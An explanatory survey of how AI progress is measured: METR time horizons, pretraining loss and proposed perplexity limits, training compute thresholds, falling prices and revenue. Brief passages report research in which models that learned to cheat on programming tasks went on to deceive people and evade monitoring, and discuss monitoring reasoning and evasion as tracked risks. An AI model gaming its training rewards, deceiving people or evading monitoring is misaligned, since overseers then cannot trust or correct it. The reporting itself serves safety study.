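In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more. Only five tasks in the suite were that long. METR noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the original series ended there.

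### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) resumed the series on 20 November with a new generation of tasks, TH2. Some would take people far longer than any task in the earlier suites, and some are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

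METR places new tasks on the same scale as old ones by how long they take a person. It can add a 40-hour task as soon as it has an estimate of that time, even if every older model would fail the task. For a long-run record, this is an advantage over a composite index, because linking new tasks to old ones does not require keeping old models running. The record's accuracy then depends on the human times, which for the longest tasks were mostly estimates even in version 1.1.

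The new figure of a working week roughly fits the old series. Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours in February, and seven months of growth at one doubling every 3.6 months multiplies that by 3.8, which gives 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra was setting records. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because starting points between 5.3 and 66 hours would give results from 20 to 250 hours. The doubling time is also in line with earlier estimates. Version 1.1 had already given 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for those since 2024. Determining whether the shortening of the doubling time since 2019 amounts to an acceleration requires looking at several series together.

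Measuring AI by task length has at least made forecasts easy to check. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By March she considered this much too conservative, and by November the longest horizon was near the top of her range. However, the tasks used to measure it changed between the forecast and the result, which could explain part of her error.

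METR publishes a second measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) groups it with the Epoch Capabilities Index as a general measure of capability. Both indexes let models write as much or as little as they need on a task, so a model scores higher if it makes good use of extra reasoning. Neither has a break in its trend in 2026.

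The long-run difficulty with the horizon itself is the cost of timing skilled people on longer tasks. About four people attempt a typical task, so a 40-hour task would take about 160 hours of work to time. Sixteen such tasks would take as long as all the timing in METR's original study. A task of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, would take almost 670 hours. If the frontier keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the work needed to time one task at the frontier will grow tenfold every year. Each new stretch of METR's scale costs more to calibrate than all the earlier ones, whereas thermometers became cheaper as the temperature record grew longer.

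Researchers can estimate how long a task takes instead of timing people on it, but estimates are less accurate. METR compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A single person's measured time is not much more accurate, with 80% of such times within a factor of three. Errors in measured times shrink as more people do the task, but additional estimates won't help if researchers all misjudge month-long projects in the same way.

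### Is an hour of human work a constant unit?

How much work someone gets done in an hour depends on who they are and what they already know. METR gave some problems from its own code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A horizon of 2 hours in contractors' time could therefore be 7 to 24 minutes for someone who knows the project. METR advises treating its tasks as work for a new hire or a freelancer.

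This factor does no harm to the trend as long as it stays the same. If every human time in the suite is too long by a factor c, every horizon is too long by the same factor:

log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h

Comparing one model's horizon with another's cancels the extra term, much as subtracting one temperature anomaly from another cancels the baseline. For the same reason, METR has always been more confident in the slope of its trend than in any single horizon.

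ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how far this holds. METR's calculation treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores people's failed attempts. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench in the original study succeeded, and if slower people tend to give up, the average time of those who finish underestimates the task's length. Including the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in task lengths as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

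METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the doubling time appear longer than it is. Suppose the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the shortest. A rise in the horizon from 4 minutes to 4 hours is 5.9 doublings, but the slower group would have needed 8 hours for the 4-hour tasks. Measured by that group's times, the rise would be 6.9 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 15% shorter than it appears. The public data do not allow a test for this error, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed.

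Noise can also make time horizons look too long. When measurements are noisy, the largest values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than METR's figures for them. METR tried to correct for this, and its estimates of frontier horizons fell by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The correction affects the newest models most, so it would make the recent trend less steep.

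A bias that varies with task length can have a large effect on the measured doubling time. METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs that OpenAI later abandoned, using engineers' estimates of how long each repair would take. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over the same period. The estimates assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR suspects that they understate the time a contractor would need, and do so more for easier repairs than for harder ones, which would widen the range of task lengths and make progress look faster. Choosing between two reasonable definitions of "an hour of work" may therefore be enough to halve the doubling time.

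The people METR times will also change over the decades. Times measured in 2025 will stay fixed, but METR will have to time people on new tasks in 2030 and 2035, and fewer of them may be willing to work without AI. METR has already met this problem in a separate trial of how much AI speeds up programmers. Some developers refused to take part, or held back certain work, because they expected AI to make it faster. If the people being timed use AI, they will get more done in an hour each year, and the horizon would rise more slowly than the models improve. If they work without it, METR will be measuring a way of working that few people still use.

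This still doesn't settle whether equal steps on the scale are equal steps in capability. METR assumes in its formula that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has such even steps. He says every available measure tracks something related to capability but not capability itself, so it could stretch some differences in capability and shrink others. Nguyen and Fithian have since identified one of these distortions.

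They reanalysed METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), which can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others, and fitted its shape to the results. The new version predicted results they had held back better than METR's formula did. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, as METR assumes, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in this suite is hardly harder for an AI model than a 2-minute one.

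With an even scale and β = 0.6, making a task ten times as long should reduce a model's success rate from, for example, 73% to 27%, but the rate barely falls between 3 and 30 minutes. A modest improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, takes a much larger one. Horizons in the flat region are also hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in the success rate moves the 50% point by many minutes. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 when METR changed its tasks, and the flat curve is one likely reason.

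The finding weakens comparisons of speed that start with GPT-4, because leaving the flat region was easier than the number of doublings implies. It weakens the comparison between 5 hours and a week less. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their curve comes from data that end at about 30 hours, so it cannot show whether the step from a week to a month is as hard as the step from an hour to four. Using f to turn hours into an evenly spaced scale of difficulty would again mean relying on a curve inferred from the models' own results, and new results could change it, as they do with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

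### Software tasks and other work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons at any one time. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. METR's headline figure is therefore like a temperature record from one region. It could represent other fields if they all kept improving together, but training methods that mainly improve coding could make them diverge.

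Even within software, METR's tasks are cleaner than most work because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks than expected from their length alone, though they improved at a similar rate on these as on the cleaner ones. METR later found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

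Companies' internal figures show a much larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. The extrapolated horizons are converted from scores on Epoch AI's index, not measured by METR, so they include any error in that conversion. Some of the remaining gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. If the companies timed tasks by how long their own experienced staff would need, METR's factor of 5 to 18 between contractors and maintainers would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2 and 7. But a constant difference between contractors and staff cannot explain why the gap is growing. Either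 models are improving faster on checkable tasks than on everyday work, or the extrapolation is too steep.

OpenAI has reported a similar result without extrapolating. Its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review.

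Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and those tasks are also the easiest to put in a time-horizon suite. The measure is therefore likely to favour the tasks that developers can train models on most effectively. METR's November update addressed this with tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have still improved at designing tests. METR rated those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar".

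Ratings like these are hard to convert into a time horizon in hours, which requires many tasks of different lengths and a clear success or failure on each attempt. Judgment tasks are rated by a few busy experts, whose standards may rise as they see better work. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

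## Is pretraining loss a steadier measure than test scores?

Pretraining loss measures how badly, on average, a model that has had no post-training predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text it was not trained on. Measuring it takes almost no skilled work, while timing people on long projects or rating the quality of a model's judgment takes many hours. Researchers need only a text and the probabilities the model gives to each next token, so they can repeat the measurement on any model they have kept.

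Pretraining loss is measured in a much steadier unit than a percentage on a test, but it leaves out everything a model learns in post-training, which has produced much of the progress since 2024.

### How the calculation works

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every point in a text, the model gives a probability to each token that could come next. For a text of N tokens,

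loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "really" a probability of 10%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 5%, the three negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 2.0. A model that gave "chocolate" 20% would have a loss of 1.5. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 makes it 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

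Loss is measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. It has a physical interpretation because a good predictor can also compress files. A program can store likely tokens with short codes and unlikely ones with long codes, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. A model's loss is therefore the average space per token that a text would take up if the model compressed it. A bit means the same today as it did in 1948, when Claude Shannon published the theory behind this kind of compression. The scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model needs 20% fewer bits than another.

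A model's loss can keep improving after its benchmark score reaches the maximum. Once a model answers a test question correctly, its score on that question can't rise, but raising the probability of the right token from 90% to 99% still cuts the loss on that token from 0.105 nats to 0.010. Loss is also useful for measuring very weak models. One that guessed evenly among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5 nats. Researchers can therefore use the same text to measure both GPT-2 and a model from 2026.

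Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. No model can predict with certainty what name a programmer will choose for a variable, for example. Nobody knows how much loss would remain.

### OpenAI's series and Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a compressor on a vast amount of data. If he is right, progress in compression is the best guide to progress in AI. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. For models from GPT-3.5 on, the company measures it on internal code that it keeps out of training.

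Private code makes a good test because a model can't have memorised it. The online notes *GPT 4.5* quote a discussion among OpenAI staff who called the codebase their best held-out text and joked that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

The table shows the main levels in OpenAI's series, with the typical probability that a model at each level gives to the right token.

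| Loss | Typical probability | Models or capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.90 | 41% | GPT-4o, and the first reasoning models, o1 and o3 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Models begin to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities |

With the fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76, a million tokens of code would shrink by only 23%, from about 179 kilobytes to 137. Yet over that range, models went from writing short programs to proving new theorems. Equal drops in loss mean equal gains in compression, but not necessarily equal gains in capability.

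Researchers have also matched capabilities to levels of loss only after those capabilities appeared. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki doesn't claim to know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 either.

That uncertainty is part of Pachocki's case for limits. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full a passage in which he expects the main methods of checking models for dangerous behaviour to become less reliable as loss falls. He would base the common limits on perplexity and other measurements. As an example of a milestone for crossing the first limit, he gives a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they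 answer.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Loss is hard to compare between companies.
- It is remote from the tests that tell developers what to do. A loss of 0.70 doesn't reveal whether a model can break into a computer network.
- It misses advances made outside pretraining.
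- Nobody knows its floor.

The unknown floor makes it hard to judge how much progress is left. If a perfect predictor would score 0.3 on OpenAI's code, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed a third of the avoidable loss. If it would score 0.6, the same fall removed 59%, and the loss has much less room to fall further.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also published Anthropic's loss curve. It runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But he argues that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning.

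His evidence compares OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

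Loss still ranks models well when their post-training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was trained to reason at length before answering, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Kaplan's figures show that a record of loss alone would not have reflected the arrival of reasoning models, one of the largest advances of the period, but they don't show that pretraining has stopped mattering.

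The gap is just as clear over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although it has since fallen quickly. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 scores 150. Anyone looking only at loss would have concluded that OpenAI made little progress in those years.

Loss can mislead even without post-training, because it rewards well-judged confidence as well as right answers. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, study a simple case in which a model always chooses between two answers with the same confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time:

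loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A more accurate model can have a higher loss. A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has an average loss of 0.50 nats. One that is right 85% of the time and 99% confident has an average loss of 0.70 nats, because its loss on each mistake is 4.6 nats.

They also prove that a very low loss can hide an error. For a wide class of language models, if the model can confidently copy one long string of 0s and 1s, there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost no loss. This can happen because loss is averaged over tokens. If a model is 99.9% sure of 999 tokens in a program and gives the remaining token a probability of 1%, its loss is still below 0.006, though the program may fail without that token. Such cases matter less over a large and varied text, and a model that predicts code better usually writes better code, but they are a reason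 to distrust small differences in loss.

### Why companies' losses are not comparable

Loss is an average per token, so companies that divide text into tokens differently can report different losses for equally good models. Suppose two companies' models each have a total loss of 100 nats on the same passage. If the first company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second splits it into 130, their losses are 1.0 and 0.77 nats per token. If both companies had to stop once loss fell below 0.80, the limit would apply only to the second.

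Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison of loss would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that correcting for this would not be hard.

They are right about the arithmetic. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, the basic units of computer storage, removes the effect. If the passage takes up 400 bytes, both models have a loss of 0.25 nats per byte, however their makers divide the text. Percentage changes are also comparable without any conversion. If each model's total loss on the passage falls from 100 to 90 nats, the first company's loss per token falls by 0.10 and the second's by 0.08, but both fall by 10%.

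The same problem can arise within one company's series. OpenAI switched to a different set of tokens with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the published curve may not correct for it. If the new set split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, an unchanged model's loss would rise from 0.90 to 0.95. That increase is larger than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and it would make OpenAI's progress around that time look smaller than it was.

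Each company also tests its models on its own code, and counting by bytes doesn't correct for that. Repetitive code is easier to predict than inventive code, so a loss of 0.25 may be easier to reach on one company's code than on another's. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's advice to compare only the shapes of the two curves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared text for all the leading companies.

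A shared text would remove most of the difficulty, but not all of it. Testers would still have to decide how much of the preceding text each model sees, since more context makes the next token easier to predict. The text would also suit some models better than others. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that OpenAI's curve partly reflects a growing share of code in its training data. If he is right, some of the fall in loss comes from more training on one kind of text.

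Keeping the text secret for decades would be harder still. Once it leaks into training data, models will predict it from memory. Testers could replace the text every few years with newly written text and run some older models on both the old and new text. This would work better than it does for benchmarks, because even the oldest models would get informative scores on the new text. Someone would have to keep the old models as they were before post-training.

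### How much capability can rise at a fixed loss

Open-weight models allow a direct test of how much loss leaves out. In November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their losses before post-training, on text written after all of them had been trained, and corrected for differences in tokens. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and its release date:

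index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c is the rate at which scores rise over time among models with the same loss. It is estimated at 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast (confidence interval 35% to 75%).

At 6.9 points a year, models with the same loss gain 20 points in about three years, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A given loss therefore doesn't correspond to the same capability for long, which is a serious defect in a measure meant to last decades.

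The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code or other material. This suggests Ord's worry about code matters little, at least for these models. But 19 models over 18 months are a small sample. The release date is also a proxy for all the other improvements over the period, such as better post-training and longer reasoning.

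Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' models, and Kaplan's examples suggest that post-training can sometimes have a much larger effect. Anthropic's index rose 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, less than a year apart, with almost no change in loss. That period included the switch to reasoning models, whereas all 19 of Ivanov's models could already reason.

If the estimate carries over, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov adds that this slowdown might still be worthwhile, and could even be the right amount.

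### What a limit would do to the measure

So far OpenAI has had good reason to measure its loss accurately, because its researchers use the number to make decisions. If there were a binding limit, a company close to it would have a reason to overstate its loss, because it could then keep developing new models.

Making a model look worse is easier than making it look better. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would notice that at once, but a milder version could be harder to spot. If a company raised the loss on one token in every thousand by 100 nats, the average loss would rise by 0.1. That would cancel more than 40% of OpenAI's improvement since GPT-3.5 and barely affect what the model could do.

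Auditors could read the training code and data, or briefly retrain a model to see whether its loss suddenly drops. But Larsen and colleagues point out that what counts as cheating may be unclear. A company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to change how the model splits text, and either could raise the measured loss. Davidmanheim still thinks loss would be harder to game than most other plausible measures, short of deliberate sabotage on a known text.

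A weather observer gains nothing by reporting a temperature half a degree too low, and a false reading would stand out against those from neighbouring stations. An AI company, however, could gain months of development by misreporting its result, and The Rupture Brief notes that each company would be measuring itself on its own private code.

Measuring loss, even honestly, would change what companies work on. If they could not lower their loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Such training can also reward undetected cheating. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

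How serious this is depends on how far post-training can go without better pretraining, which nobody knows. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Such systems could probably build more capable ones without crossing the limit.

Unused advances would also pile up because, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. By Ivanov's figures, lower loss accounts for about 6.4 of the 13.3 points that open-weight models gain each year. If research continued at the same pace under a two-year limit, nearly 13 points of unused progress could accumulate by the time it ended, and a company might gain most of that with a single new model. The same jump could happen if one company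 broke the agreement or if someone stole the new methods.

Kaplan would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. An index of overall capability reflects the effects of post-training, but its scale depends on a changing collection of tests. Using it alongside loss would make cheating harder, since a company would have to distort both, but loss would still miss post-training and the index would still lack a fixed scale.

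### Why the AI Futures Project supports a limit anyway

Larsen and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Despite their criticisms, they think it would help if the leading companies stopped training models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They want to slow AI development now because they consider companies' safety methods and security inadequate and society unprepared. For that purpose, it matters little that nobody knows how low perplexity can go or which abilities will appear at which level.

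They accept that unused advances would build up, but argue that a delay still gives people more time and does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs that benefit. Companies might also lift the limit gradually, or never lift it. They expect that people would notice flagrant gaming and improve the rules. A number is also harder to fudge than a promise to write a convincing safety case, the main alternative they compare it with on this point.

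They see the gap around post-training as a reason to add limits later. A weak standard could do harm by taking the place of a better one, but they think a first working agreement would more likely make stricter ones easier to reach. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging compliance, and Pachocki's essay doesn't name one. They would favour the plan much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods, so that fewer unused advances could accumulate.

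## Do computing power or economic effects give a longer record?

The measures of general capability described so far go back to 2019 at the earliest. Estimates of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, go back to the 1950s. Training compute is the obvious candidate for AI's Keeling curve because it is a cause of capability, as carbon dioxide is a cause of warming. Some economic statistics go back even further and may eventually show AI's effects.

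### Seventy years of training compute

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Its meaning hasn't changed since 1950, and the scale has a true zero and no upper limit. One of the earliest entries, at about 40 operations, is Theseus, a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950 to learn its way through a maze. The largest recent models took more than 10²⁶ operations.

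*Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) compiled the original series from over 120 models. The database that grew out of it, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, covered more than 3,000 models by September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers have spent more.

The growth rate depends on which models are included. Epoch AI's trend covers "notable" models, such as those with a record score on a recognised benchmark, over 1,000 citations or many users. The 2022 study also reports that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, which works out at 6.8-fold a year. The higher figure probably comes from comparing the largest models of 2022 with ordinary ones of 2010.

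Companies rarely publish their training compute, so researchers usually have to estimate it. If they know a model's size and how much text it read, they can use a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion of them and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. For companies that disclose less, researchers multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of the chips' capacity used, and may have to guess several of these figures.

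Epoch AI's researchers treat their best estimates as accurate to within a factor of about 3, and their most speculative ones to within a factor of about 30. Errors of this size hardly matter over seventy years. But compute grows 4.4-fold a year, so a factor of 3 equals nine months of growth, and the series is a poor guide to which of this year's models took more compute to train.

The errors may also be mostly overestimates. On 4 December 2026, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate how much compute Claude models take to train. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), he said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far less. These include models that advanced the frontier.

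### Why the same compute buys more capability each year

A given amount of carbon dioxide in the air traps about as much heat now as it did in 1958, other things being equal. A given amount of training compute, however, produces a more capable model each year because developers find better methods and data. Researchers sometimes combine the two in a single figure:

effective compute = operations × efficiency

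If operations grow 4.4-fold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, as in Epoch AI's central estimate, effective compute grows 26-fold. Growth in operations accounts for only 45% of that increase on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows only threefold, the share rises to 57%. The rate of efficiency growth is too uncertain to correct the series with much confidence.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the improvement directly by combining model designs and training texts from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But the study covered only pretraining and used small models and fairly easy tests, so it probably misses some of the gains at the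 frontier.

backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish's figure includes post-training, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may raise capability by much more or less than one used for pretraining. Unlike greenhouse gases, the two have no fixed conversion rate.

Training compute also leaves out the compute that models use while answering. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes methods that help only up to the largest amount of compute a model used per task in training from methods that keep helping beyond it. With the second kind, a model that never used more than $10 of compute on a problem in training might solve harder problems with $1,000 of compute. Its training compute would be the same at either budget, and a test with a small budget would underestimate what it can do.

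A company's total compute would include much of what the count for a single model leaves out, such as experiments and producing artificial training data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But the total also includes serving customers, so it can rise because a product is popular. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

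### Legal thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. Compute is attractive as a measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, but can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

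Compute is not a reliable guide to capability. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP. Ranking models by compute would place it above most of the Claude models of 2026, and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover it but miss newer, stronger models.

McCandlish said "most" models and did not list them, so Anthropic's largest models could still be above the line, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN. Outsiders cannot check the figures, and claiming to train models more efficiently than competitors is good publicity. But McCandlish acknowledges that disclosure puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic has recommended since June a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most.

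Lowering the compute threshold helps for a while. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations now will need 10²⁵ in about 15 months. If it falls threefold a year, the same drop takes about 25 months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capability, and nobody knows well how fast they would need to lower it.

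A fixed threshold also covers more models as training budgets grow. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Some of these will be far behind the frontier by then. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute is still useful as a first filter, particularly if a law also covers models that show certain capabilities, but it cannot define a lasting limit on capability.

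### The falling price of a fixed score

Another approach is to fix the level of performance and track its price. The economist William Nordhaus did this for light, going back to the oil lamps of ancient Babylon. A lumen is the same amount of light whether it comes from an oil lamp or an LED, so he could compare how many hours people had to work to pay for it over thousands of years.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

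The price of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time. It falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach the score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. Because of this slowdown, the average rate depends on the mix of new and old scores, and an index with more recently reached scores would fall faster even if nothing else changed.

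*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. Prices can also fall because investors cover part of the cost. Nils H. Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, expects the decline would look much flatter if AI companies' losses were included.

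These figures show how quickly an existing ability becomes widely affordable, which matters for both misuse and business. They don't measure abilities that no model had before. The 725-fold fall in the price of a GPQA answer could have happened without any improvement in the best models.

### Revenue, paid work and productivity

Revenue is measured in dollars, which statisticians already know how to adjust for inflation, and it has no maximum. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Customers can respond to a better model within months, so revenue doesn't lag far behind capability. But the record is short, because chatbots hardly earned anything before 2023.

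The argument for using economic measures as the main summary of AI progress is that buyers judge the whole product on work they care about. Fooling thousands of customers for years is harder than training a model to do well on a benchmark. Revenue also reflects post-training, reliability and good tools without anyone having to decide how much each counts.

Revenue measures how much AI is used, which can change independently of AI's ability. If the price of some capability falls 13-fold in a year and customers buy ten times as much of it, revenue from it falls by 23%, although AI has become no worse at anything. Revenue can also rise for years after a model's release because more people discover it. A model that a company keeps to itself earns nothing directly. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index in November 2026, against 179.4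 for Fable 5.2, its best released model.

Tests built from paid work can be run without waiting for customers to adopt AI. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 48% of the comparisons. Three months later, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched in October 2025, consists of 240 complete freelance projects. The best agent at launch did 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept.

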